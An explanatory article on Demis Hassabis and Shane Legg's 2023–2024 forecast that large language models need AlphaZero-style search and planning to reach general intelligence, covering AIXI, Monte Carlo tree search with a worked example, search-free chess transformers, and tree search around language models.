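# The forecast that language models need search and planning to reach general intelligence

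## What was forecast, and by whom

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and they underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. In 2023 and 2024, two founders of Google DeepMind, chief executive Demis Hassabis and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg, forecast that these models would be part of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) but would probably not be enough on their own. They expected much of what was missing to come from DeepMind's earlier research on programs that look ahead through many possible courses of action before choosing one. The best known of these programs is AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go.

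### The basic terms

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Mathematically, it reduces the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). To write an answer, the software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. This loop doesn't require the model to compare two possible answers or check how a sentence will continue, although a network may learn to do something similar internally if that improves its predictions. The model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time.

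Hassabis and Legg use "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In an October 2023 interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg said that no single exam or game would be enough to identify one. Testers would first run a very broad suite of tasks on which human performance was known, then look for anything that people can typically do and the machine cannot. If a serious effort found nothing, Legg would call the machine an AGI for practical purposes.

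Search means examining many candidates, such as chess moves or lines of a proof, scoring them, and keeping the good ones. Planning is finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. A planner can work much better with a world model, a learned predictor of what state follows from a state and an action, because it can then try out an action without taking it. Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, contrasted such planning with reactive systems, which learn a direct mapping from what they perceive to what they do. Reactive systems take little computation to run, but they need a great deal of experience and adapt badly when the value of an outcome changes.

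### The statements of 2023 and 2024

In mid-2023, while Google was still training the first Gemini, Hassabis described it as combining some strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4*. AlphaGo used tree search and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. In a podcast interview that July, transcribed by Podchaser, he said chatbots lacked planning, reasoning and memory, and called these vital for reaching AGI.

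Legg made the clearest argument for search in his October interview. He granted that language models can blend what they have seen into new combinations, such as Harry Potter as a rap. But he argued that real creativity means searching a space of possibilities and finding a good one hidden there. His example was AlphaGo's Move 37, which the program at first judged unlikely and rated highly only after searching. He thought the language models of the day were mostly mimicking the human ingenuity in their data, and he did not expect any system to go truly beyond its data "until we have powerful search in the process".

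Part of this reasoning goes back to Legg's doctoral work on measuring intelligence, which drew on AIXI, a theoretical design for a general agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts from an ideal sequence predictor called Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable explanation of the data so far and favours the simpler ones. No computer can run it. AIXI turns this predictor into an agent by adding a reward signal and a search over future actions. Legg told Patel that anyone with a superb predictor has therefore solved a lot of the problem, and that a general agent is "just sort of another step". The forecast likewise treats prediction as the larger part and search as the addition. But AIXI is an ideal machine with unlimited computation, and its design does not show that a real network trained only to predict could never learn to search internally.

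When Gemini launched in December 2023, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised advances in planning and memory for later versions (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023, *Introducing Gemini*). Hassabis told Platformer in *Google unveils Gemini* that AGI would need critical capabilities that current systems lacked, including planning and longer context windows. He also thought there was a lot more to gain from scaling, meaning training larger models on more data with more computation.

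Two months later, he told Patel in *Demis Hassabis* that large models were a "necessary, but probably insufficient" component of AGI. He said DeepMind was working on planning mechanisms like those of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, that would use the model to make concrete plans for achieving goals in the world. This might involve chaining lines of reasoning together and using search to explore huge spaces of possibility. Later in the conversation, he bet that the final system would contain large multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, with "additional planning search on top".

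In April 2024 Hassabis extended the comparison to hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to state false things as fact. The Asia Business Daily's *"Massive AI Investment Warned to Trigger Scams Like Cryptocurrency," DeepMind Founder Cautions* reported that he likened fact-checking to the way AlphaGo worked: its network did not simply play the first move that came up. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, expressed a similar view that July. According to Fortune (2024), he expected a couple more generations of scaling to bring considerable progress, and the field then to need further algorithmic breakthroughs. His team was looking for ways to let a model consider several plausible outputs and reason about which made most sense. By December 2024 Hassabis saw diminishing returns from size across the industry. He told Axios (*Gemini 2.0 is the next chapter for Google AI*, 2024) that AGI probably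 needed two or three more breakthroughs on the level of deep reinforcement learning or transformers, the network design behind language models.

Hassabis and Legg had a stake in this forecast. They had founded the laboratory that built AlphaGo, and Hassabis made several of these remarks while promoting Gemini, for which DeepMind's experience with planning was a selling point. But Hassabis and his co-authors were already discussing planning with rich internal models, rapid memory for single events and learning without forgetting in 2017, years before ChatGPT, so he did not invent this list of missing abilities to explain away a competitor's lead. He may still have applied a research programme made for game-playing agents to a kind of system that would fail in other ways.

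### Three claims and their hedges

The forecast combines three claims that could each be true or false independently: large models are necessary for general intelligence, they are not enough, and search, planning and learned models of the world will provide what they lack.

Hassabis said large models were clearly needed, though the claim he argued for was weaker. When Patel asked whether AGI might come from reinforcement learning alone, Hassabis answered that in theory it might, and that some researchers at Google DeepMind were working on systems that begin with no data and build all their knowledge from scratch. But he saw no sense in giving up what humanity has already written down, and thought that starting from a large model was by far the quickest and most plausible way. On this reading, his claim is about the likely route to AGI, and only an AGI built by another route would refute it.

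Forecasters hedged most on the claim that large models are not enough. In July 2023 Hassabis said he was "agnostic" on whether existing systems would scale all the way. In February 2024 he said that whether scaling would hit a wall was an "empirical question" and that no one knew the answer. He described his own view, that both scaling and invention were necessary, as "a loose betting", and said DeepMind split its effort about evenly between the two. Later in 2024 he told the Financial Times, as The Decoder reported, that there seemed to be no limit to how far one could push the models. Legg was even less worried. He saw no major obstacles ahead, thought that several years of research would probably deal with all the known shortcomings, and put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%.

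Hassabis also volunteered evidence against his own forecast. He told Patel that five or more years earlier, he would have said that forming concepts and abstractions might take an extra algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps something closer to how the brain works. Large models had then learned some form of both implicitly, from scale and data. Scaling had largely overturned a belief of the same type as his 2024 forecast. That is a good reason to test for each predicted limitation instead of deducing it from how the models work, though one such case does not make the later forecast wrong.

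The claim that search and planning will fill the gap is the most specific of the three and the easiest to get wrong. Large models could be insufficient for a reason that search doesn't address. Memory could be one such reason, since Legg treated it as fairly separate from step-by-step reasoning. The remarks by Dean and Hassabis about breakthroughs still to come support the view that scale is not enough, but they give little evidence on whether tree search in particular is the remedy.

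People seem to manage without Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used, which grows a tree of possible futures and spends most effort on the most promising branches. Hassabis himself pointed out that human brains are not built for it. He estimated that for a single decision in a board game, a traditional chess engine may look at roughly millions of possible moves, AlphaZero at tens of thousands of positions, and a human grandmaster at a few hundred. He concluded that a better model of the game allows a smaller search, and suggested that Einstein had reached relativity through an extremely accurate mental model of physics with only a little searching. If so, the amount of search AGI needs depends on how good the underlying model becomes. A good enough model might need so little that it would be hard to tell whether the forecast had come true.

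Patel raised the further difficulty that a game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which gives the program a goal, while a train of thought in ordinary language has no such score. Hassabis agreed that the right objective is much harder to define for real-world problems, but thought scientific problems usually offer some way to specify the goal. His answer suggests that search and planning would help most in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and leaves open how much they would help elsewhere.

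### What the models were supposed to lack

Together, the interviewees say language models lack five things concrete enough to test: long plans, results beyond the training data, reliability, a model of the world to plan with, and a form of memory between the context window and the weights.

The missing ability Hassabis mentioned most often was making long plans. He had in mind assistants that complete tasks as well as provide information, and he told Axios that a system on the way to AGI must reason, break problems down and carry out actions in the world. The cleanest test of planning gives a system a starting state, a list of permitted actions and a goal, then measures how its success rate changes as the shortest solution gets longer. Success at real work is a looser test, because a worker can often get through a long job without a plan by reacting to each step as it comes.

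Legg's remark about stepping beyond the training data is harder to make precise, because he allowed that models already produced novel blends. A fair test would require a result that nobody had found before and that others can verify, such as a proof of an open conjecture or a faster algorithm. A system could pass that test and still lack a further level of originality that Hassabis described. In early 2024 he thought AI systems could search large spaces for a solution once somebody had stated the problem with a clear objective, but could hardly come up with the right question themselves, which he called the hardest part of science. He still listed creativity among the difficulties when Kantrowitz (2025) interviewed him in January 2025.

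Hassabis judged the models of early 2024 too unreliable for scientific work. He and Dean described a remedy in which the model produces several candidate answers and checks them before committing to one. This should help when the right answer is among the candidates and the system can recognise it. It should help much less when the model never learned the relevant fact, because it would then need to look the fact up rather than compare guesses. Error rates on factual questions are therefore only a partial test of the remedy.

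Legg called language models "world models of a kind", and Hassabis wanted to make them more accurate and more reliable. Neither man said that they had no model of the world. In Hassabis's view, they lacked the ability to use such a model for what he called imagination, which meant combining different parts of what one knows to simulate a new situation, and planning with the result. He had studied this in people as a neuroscientist. One can therefore ask two questions about a system: how accurately it predicts the consequences of an action it has not seen taken, and whether it uses those predictions when it chooses what to do.

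Legg compared language models' memory with the brain's. The context window resembles working memory, which is quick and short-lived, and the weights resemble the cortex, which learns slowly and keeps general patterns. People also have episodic memory, which depends on the hippocampus and lets them hear a name once and recall it the next day. Language models had no equivalent, and Legg expected the solution to be "architectural in nature". Hassabis wanted an assistant to remember what a user had said a hundred conversations ago, and did not think a longer context window was the same thing. Continuing to train the weights runs into catastrophic forgetting, a problem Hassabis et al. had described in 2017, in which a network learning a second task overwrites the weights that served the first. Continual learning means lasting change from new experience without that loss. Software that saves notes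 to a file and feeds them back into the context window might meet the practical need, but it would not confirm Legg's prediction that the architecture had to change.

### Between two other positions

Hassabis and Legg's position fell between two others. One was that scale would suffice. Patel summarized the strong version of this view as the claim that enough computation, applied to a wide enough range of data, produces intelligence. A critic of scaling wrote in Fortune (2025) that nearly all the leading figures in deep learning had fiercely rejected the suggestion that the approach was hitting a wall. This is an opponent's account, but it quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, mocking the idea. LeCun also represents the other position, since he defends deep learning in general but holds that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.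 Hassabis has explicitly rejected that view, as recently as January 2026 in an interview with Big Technology. The three camps can agree on every weakness of a given chatbot and still disagree about whether to train a bigger one, add planning to it, or start from a different kind of model.

### What "language models alone" can mean

Whether later results bear out the forecast depends on what counts as a language model working alone. Three readings are in use.

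| Reading | What happens when a question comes in | Where any search takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model alone | The network writes its answer directly, without extended reasoning | Only inside the network's own computation |
| Reasoning model | A network with further training by reinforcement learning writes a long chain of thought, then the answer | In the text the model writes, where it can try an approach, drop it and try another |
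| Outside search | A separate program calls the model many times, scores the results and decides which to develop further | In the program, for which the model supplies candidates and sometimes scores |

A reasoning model and an outside search both use extra test-time compute, which is computation spent answering a question rather than training the model. They differ in what controls the next step, which is the network in a reasoning model and a program written by people in an outside search. The chatbots of 2023 belong with the pretrained models in this scheme because they mostly answered without extended reasoning, although their makers had tuned them on human feedback to be helpful.

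Hassabis and Legg were speaking about the chatbots of the time, before any company had released a reasoning model. Legg compared a chatbot's way of answering to a person "blurting out the first thing", and wanted systems that would reason step by step about their options and the likely consequences. Hassabis mentioned chained reasoning and search together. Reasoning models fit much of that description, although they have no AlphaZero-like planner on top of the language model. Their successes could therefore mean either that the predicted missing part has arrived or that language models never needed a separate planner.

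A result from the Gemini launch was already ambiguous in this way. Pichai and Hassabis announced that Gemini Ultra, the largest version, had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem-solving in 57 subjects, and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. They said that letting the model think more carefully about difficult questions had significantly improved on its first impression. If "alone" means the pretrained model answering directly, the result supports the forecast, because the model did worse without the added deliberation. If written-out reasoning is part of what a language model does, the result counts against the forecast, because a language model outperformed the experts without a separate planner. And if the deliberation consists of a separate program that collects many answers and picks one, the result is evidence for adding search to a model, in a very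 simple form.

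## How AlphaGo-style search works and why a predictor might need it

An agent has to choose what to do, not just estimate what will happen as a predictor does. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, does both with a single formula, so it shows what a planner would add to a very good predictor.

### The planner inside AIXI

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which is an observation together with a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Given the history h of all its actions and percepts so far, it takes the action a with the highest value Q(h, a). In simplified form:

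Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(hae, a′) ]

The factor ξ(e | h, a) is the predictor, which gives the probability of receiving percept e after taking action a. AIXI computes it as a weighted average of the predictions of every program that might be producing its percepts. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and programs that predict badly lose weight as the history grows. The sum over e then averages over every percept that might come next.

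Inside the brackets, r is the reward that arrives with percept e, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. The last term, which makes AIXI plan, is the value of the best action a′ at the next step, once the history includes a and e. To find that value, AIXI applies the whole formula again to the longer history, and then again to a still longer one. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) attributes AIXI's planning ability to this alternation between maximizing over actions and summing over percepts.

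The alternation amounts to an exhaustive search through a tree of futures. With ten possible actions and ten possible percepts at each step, looking ten steps ahead means searching 10²⁰ futures. The predictor cannot be computed at all, because it would have to run every program, and no method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever halt, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains. Hutter also defined a bounded version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and gives each a fixed running time.

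According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), no agent earns more expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments when simpler environments carry more weight. Another agent can still beat AIXI in a particular environment. AIXI also explores without being told to, because an action that reduces its uncertainty tends to raise the rewards it can expect later.

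The "another step" from predictor to agent that Legg described to Patel is, in this formula, a single maximum applied repeatedly. That repetition makes the number of possible futures explode, so a practical agent must choose well after examining only a tiny fraction of them. The formula also requires more of its predictor than text prediction does. AIXI must predict what would follow from every action available to it, including actions nobody has tried, while a language model is trained to predict what people actually wrote.

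### Moving the planning into the predictor

Hutter himself co-wrote a reply to this picture. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), defined an agent called Self-AIXI that has two predictors, one for its environment and one for its own behaviour. It uses almost the same formula as AIXI. Where AIXI assumes that it will take the best possible action at every later step, Self-AIXI assumes that it will go on acting as it usually does:

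Replace maxₐ′ Q(hae, a′) with Σₐ′ ζ(a′ | hae) · Q(hae, a′)

Here ζ is the self-predictor, which gives the probability that the agent will take action a′. The agent therefore optimizes only its current action. It still improves, because the action it picks is at least as good, by its own estimates, as its usual behaviour. Better actions become part of the history, the self-predictor learns to expect them, and the agent's next estimates are based on a slightly more competent future self. AIXI discards its planning after each observation and starts again, whereas Self-AIXI keeps the results in what it has learned. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning may work similarly, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

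Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of the two agents in five test environments, and the self-predicting one did better in three and equally well in two. Their proof that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's assumes that an unusual action does not leave the agent much further from optimal play than its normal actions would. They conjectured that this holds except in exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a counterexample: for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment and a way of measuring simplicity for which a self-predicting agent that plans that many steps never converges to the ideal planner. Self-AIXI, which plans one step, therefore does not always converge to AIXI.

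Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repaired the argument by making Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time. They proved that this version comes close to optimal in the long run, with a shortfall that depends on how often it acts at random. They also introduced AIQI, an agent that has no model of the environment. AIQI uses the record of its past actions and the rewards that followed to predict the total reward that would follow each action it could take now. It takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random choices. Although AIQI never simulates a future, Kim and Lee proved that it comes as close to optimal as one likes, given suitable settings, enough time, and a predictor that can represent the true answer among its hypotheses.

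So with endless experience, an agent can eventually do without planning when it chooses an action. But the guarantee sets no limit on how long this takes, and the theory assumes a perfect learner that never forgets. Kim and Lee also showed that AIQI can fail when it learns from another agent's behaviour, because it then estimates how well each action turned out for that agent. Suppose a chess sacrifice wins only if the player follows it up accurately. In a record of games by weak players, who usually spoil the follow-up, the sacrifice will look like a mistake, and an agent that learns only from the record will avoid it. AIXI would not have this problem, because it plans its own follow-up. A language model pretrained on human text is in a similar position to the chess agent, although reinforcement learning on its own attempts can change that.

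Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, accept that the predictor could in principle do most of the hard work in AIXI. They still take AIXI to suggest adding explicit planning, including search at answering time, to a broad predictor. They leave open how closely today's agent scaffolds match that ideal, and how much of the decision-making models trained with reinforcement learning pick up implicitly. Legg's "another step" therefore describes one way of building a general agent, and the theory allows others.

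### How AlphaZero chooses a move

DeepMind's game programs make planning practical by using a learned predictor to select which possible lines of play to examine. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from games by human experts and then from playing itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone, starting with random moves, and combined AlphaGo's two networks into one (Google DeepMind, 2017). AlphaZero then applied the same design to chess and its Japanese relative, shogi.

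*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a board position and produces a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each possible move, and the value estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The policy helps the search choose which moves to examine, and the value lets it judge a position without playing the game to the end.

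Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses these outputs to build a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. For each move a from a position s, the program stores the policy's probability P(s, a), the number of visits N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions that those visits reached. Each simulation has four phases:

1. Selection. From the root, the program follows the move with the highest score, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
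2. Expansion. It adds that position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move.
3. Evaluation. The network supplies a probability for each of those moves and a value for the position. Older versions of the method judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game, which is where "Monte Carlo" comes from.
4. Backup. The program passes the value back up the path to the root, adding one visit to each move along the way and updating its average. The sign flips at each level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

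The selection phase decides where the effort goes. Gao (2017) sets out the rule in slides on *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero: add a bonus to the average value and take the move with the highest total. Written out, the score of a move is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where N(s) is the total number of visits to the position and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The bonus is large for moves that the policy favours. It shrinks as a move collects visits of its own, and it grows slowly while the program is busy with other moves. Even a move with a tiny probability will therefore get a visit if the search goes on long enough.

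After its simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. Visit counts are more reliable than average values, because a single lucky evaluation can give a rarely visited move a high average.

### A worked example, and Move 37

Take a position with two moves of interest, and let c = 1.5. The favourite has a probability of 0.90 and an average value that stays at 0.10. The unlikely move has a probability of 0.01 and a starting value of 0. The remaining probability belongs to other moves, which the example leaves out. At first every visit goes to the favourite:

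| Visits to the favourite | Score of the favourite | Score of the unlikely move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 + 0.134 = 0.234 | 0 + 0.150 = 0.150 |
| 200 | 0.10 + 0.095 = 0.195 | 0 + 0.212 = 0.212 |

With these numbers, the unlikely move's score overtakes the favourite's at 179 visits, and the program then tries the unlikely move for the first time. Suppose the network gives the resulting position a value of 0.6 for the player who is choosing. The unlikely move's score jumps to about 0.70, against 0.20 for the favourite, so the search keeps returning to it. If deeper simulations keep giving a value of 0.6, the favourite will get no further visits until the total passes about 4,400. After 800 simulations, the unlikely move has 621 visits and the favourite has 179, so the program plays the unlikely move, even though its own policy gave that move a probability of only 1%.

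The outcome also depends on the number of simulations, the value returned by the first visit, and the probability the policy gives the move. A search that stopped after 100 simulations would never have tried the move. If the first visit had returned −0.2, perhaps because the network misjudged the position, the search would not have tried the move again until about 1,900 simulations. And if the policy had given the move a probability of one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, the search would not have tried it at all until about 460,000 simulations. A policy that badly underestimates a move can therefore keep a search of practical length from trying it, even though the search would reach it eventually.

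Move 37, in the second game against Lee, is the best-known case of such a discovery. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Legg's account, in which search led AlphaGo to choose a move that had looked unlikely, fits the mechanism well.

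However, a search will choose an unlikely move only if it rates the resulting positions highly, and AlphaGo rated positions partly with a value network trained on self-play. Part of what made Move 37 possible was therefore already in the network's weights, which held knowledge that human players lacked about which positions lead to wins. Legg is right that copying human moves would not have produced Move 37. But the example gives weaker support to the claim that only search at the moment of choosing can take a system beyond its human data, because self-play training had already taken AlphaGo part of the way.

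A chess game shows in more detail how the preferred move can change during a search. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) traces AlphaZero's search tree at one point in a game against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, showing the most visited positions at intervals from a hundred simulations to a million. AlphaZero explored pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually played another pawn move, to d5.

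### Training the network on its own searches

AlphaZero also uses search to produce its training data. It plays games against itself, running a search before every move. In training, each search had 800 simulations. The program saves each position together with the share of visits that every move received, written π, and the final result of the game, written z. It then adjusts the network to reduce

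(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's value v towards the actual result. The second pulls its policy p towards the visit shares. In the worked example, the unlikely move received 621 of 800 visits, so the training would push its probability from 0.01 towards 0.78. The next time a similar position came up, the network would suggest the move immediately, and the search could spend its simulations on looking further ahead.

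This gives a loop in which search improves on the network's initial choice of move, and training then makes the improved choice the network's new starting point. Self-AIXI works on the same principle but improves each choice with one step, while AlphaZero uses hundreds of simulations. During self-play, AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the root because it might otherwise never search moves it has learned to rate as unlikely.

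For the 2017 version of AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate games and 64 second-generation ones to train the networks. The chess network learned from 44 million games in about nine hours, and AlphaZero had overtaken the chess program Stockfish after four hours. In their 2018 match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

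The chess result surprised many specialists because programs with MCTS had been much weaker than those with alpha-beta search, the method Stockfish uses. Alpha-beta search looks for the line in which both sides play best and discards branches that cannot affect the answer. Its result can therefore depend on a single evaluation at the end of one line, and any large error in that evaluation passes directly to the root of the search tree. MCTS averages over many positions, so a neural network's errors tend to cancel out. This matters for any plan to add search to a learned model, since all such models make mistakes.

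AlphaZero had some advantages that few real problems offer. The programmers gave it the complete rules, so the search could compute exactly which position a move would lead to. The rules also determined when a game was over and who had won, which gave the training an unambiguous score. A later program, MuZero, learned its own model for planning, but its training also relied on a score.

AlphaZero's designers trained a separate network for each of its three games, and a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. The same method worked for all three games, but knowledge learned in one did not transfer to the others. This helps explain why Hassabis wanted to start from a large model instead of from nothing.

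### What search adds to a trained network

Researchers can measure what search contributes by switching it off and letting the network play alone. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, as part of a chess tournament between programs in which each pair played 400 games. The entrants included AlphaZero, Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero (an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design) and the researchers' own 270-million-parameter transformer, which used no search. Transformers are the type of network that underlies language models. Playing strength is measured in Elo points, and a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.

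| Player | Tournament Elo | Chess puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer without search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

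AlphaZero can play from its policy alone by choosing the move to which the network gives the highest probability. To play from its value network alone, it has to compare the positions that its legal moves lead to, which is a very shallow form of looking ahead. With 400 simulations, AlphaZero is 478 Elo points stronger than the value-only version, enough for an expected score of about 94% against it, and 693 points stronger than the policy-only version.

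Hassabis gave Patel rough figures to show that a better model needs less search. The published match figures are much higher, but the contrast between AlphaZero and a traditional engine is similar. In the 2018 paper, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. In the earlier matches, which allowed a minute for each move, the rates would come to nearly 5 million positions per move for AlphaZero and about 4 billion for Stockfish. Hassabis's figure for AlphaZero, tens of thousands of positions, is what it would search in a second or less. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, while searching roughly one ten-thousandth as many positions.

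AlphaZero examines fewer positions than Stockfish but runs a large neural network on each one, which takes much more computation than Stockfish's evaluation. Its total computation is therefore not proportionally lower. Still, Leela's results support Hassabis's point. Its value network plays nearly as well without search as AlphaZero does with 400 simulations, so a better network can replace a good deal of searching. Yet the same 400 simulations add 440 points to Leela's value network, almost as much as they add to AlphaZero's. If language models behave in the same way, an improving model would need less search to reach a given level but would still gain from more. Two chess engines are weak evidence for a general rule, though, especially as they differ in training and design.

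### How much of the search a network can learn

Ruoss and colleagues built their transformer to find out whether a network could learn the results of a search well enough to play without one. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. The transformer learned to predict which of 128 ranges each estimate fell into. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

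Memorization cannot explain the transformer's strength, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the puzzle test had appeared in training, yet the transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the transformer found the entire sequence of moves. Larger versions of the transformer played better, and one with 9 million parameters had a tournament rating of 2025.

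The 270-million-parameter transformer, which doesn't use search, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. This can't be compared directly with the 2470 rating of AlphaZero, which does use search, because an Elo rating measures results against a particular group of opponents. AlphaZero's rating comes from a tournament between programs, where the transformer rated lower, at 2299. The researchers had fixed the tournament scale to match the transformer's rating against bots on Lichess.

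They offered three possible reasons why the transformer did so much better against people than against bots. People tend to resign when they are losing badly, while bots play on and give the transformer a chance to spoil a won game. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The transformer also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do.

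The transformer sometimes spoiled won games because it rates each move afresh and doesn't carry a plan from one turn to the next. In one position it could force checkmate in either three moves or five. Both options fell into its highest range of winning chances, so it had no basis for choosing between them. On the next turn it might switch to a different winning line, and could keep switching without ever finishing the game. The researchers dealt with this by using Stockfish, a search engine for chess, whenever the transformer's top five moves all had a winning chance above 99%. The player without search therefore had some help from search at the end of games it was already winning.

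The transformer also remained 412 points behind the version of Stockfish that had produced its training data, which implies an expected score of about 9% against it. It was 171 points behind AlphaZero with search. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger network would close the gap to Stockfish or whether a different design would be necessary. Either way, they did not expect this kind of training to make a network much stronger than the engine it learned from. AlphaZero's training does not have this limit, because its search keeps finding better moves than the network would choose alone.

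The chess results therefore support a narrower claim than "a predictor needs search", because a network can learn to play very well without searching during play. However, this network's training data contained 15 billion judgments that a search engine had made. A model can also learn some chess from ordinary text. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that OpenAI had not built for chess, had a rating of 1755 against bots on Lichess and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. Its play was far better than random, but its rating was 544 points below that of the transformer that had learned from Stockfish.

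### Looking ahead inside a network

A network without an outside search may still look ahead in its internal computation. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela's policy network, a transformer that handles each square of the board much as a language model handles a token, so they could interfere with its internal activity one square at a time. In positions with a single clear best line of play, interfering with the square where the player's following move would land often damaged the choice of the current move much more than interfering with other squares. A simple probe trained on the network's internal activity also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

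The interference test is stronger evidence than the probe because it changed the network's move, whereas a probe might pick up information the network never uses. But the experiment covered positions selected for having one forcing line. Following one line a few moves deep is much less than a tree search does, since a tree search compares many lines and drops the bad ones.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, reports a related finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often had candidate words for the final rhyme active internally before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed one of these words or put in another, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to the new ending. A model that produces one token at a time can therefore choose an ending first and write towards it. This counts against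 the strong view that language models only react to the text so far, at least over a line of verse.

A transformer's internal look-ahead is limited because the network has a fixed number of layers and does the same amount of computation for every position. Ruoss and colleagues found that deeper chess networks generally played better when the total number of parameters was held constant, but the gains ended at around 16 layers. A tree search has no fixed depth and can run a hundred simulations for an easy move and a million for a hard one.

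## Running a tree search around a language model

The most literal way to act on the forecast is to run a tree search like AlphaZero's with a language model proposing the branches, which can be pieces of text, moves or actions. The rules of chess define what counts as a move and when the game is over, but for ordinary text the designer must decide both, and must also find a way to distinguish promising half-finished answers from hopeless ones.

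### Steps, scores and stopping

A step can be as small as a token or as large as a paragraph. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recommends steps small enough for the model to produce several different and promising versions, but big enough for a scorer to judge whether a version could lead to a solution. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too big to produce coherently.

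In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried both sentences and tokens as the steps in a tree search. With sentences, their trees for school mathematics problems needed at most eight levels. There are too many possible sentences to list, so the program sampled up to six at each point and could not find solutions that continued with any other sentence. With tokens, the program could consider the model's 50 most likely options, but a tree 64 levels deep covered only about 50 words.

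The language model itself can produce the score, using a second prompt to rate the work so far. A separate network trained on examples of success and failure can also do this. Researchers call such a network a process reward model if it scores each step and an outcome reward model if it scores only finished answers. For some tasks, a checker can provide the score, such as a test suite that runs a finished program. The search usually stops when it has found an answer that scores well enough, when it has used up its budget, or when every open branch seems unlikely to succeed.

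The simplest searches outside the model sample several complete answers and choose one, without building a tree. Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Majority voting keeps the final answer that occurs most often. A tree search has to beat both methods to justify its extra computation.

### The first attempts

Yao and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24, in which the player must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4 proposed one equation at a time and rated whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, and the program kept the five best candidates at each step. Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of 100 hard puzzles, while GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote a single chain of thought. About 60% of those chains had already gone wrong in the first equation, and the model had no way to go back.

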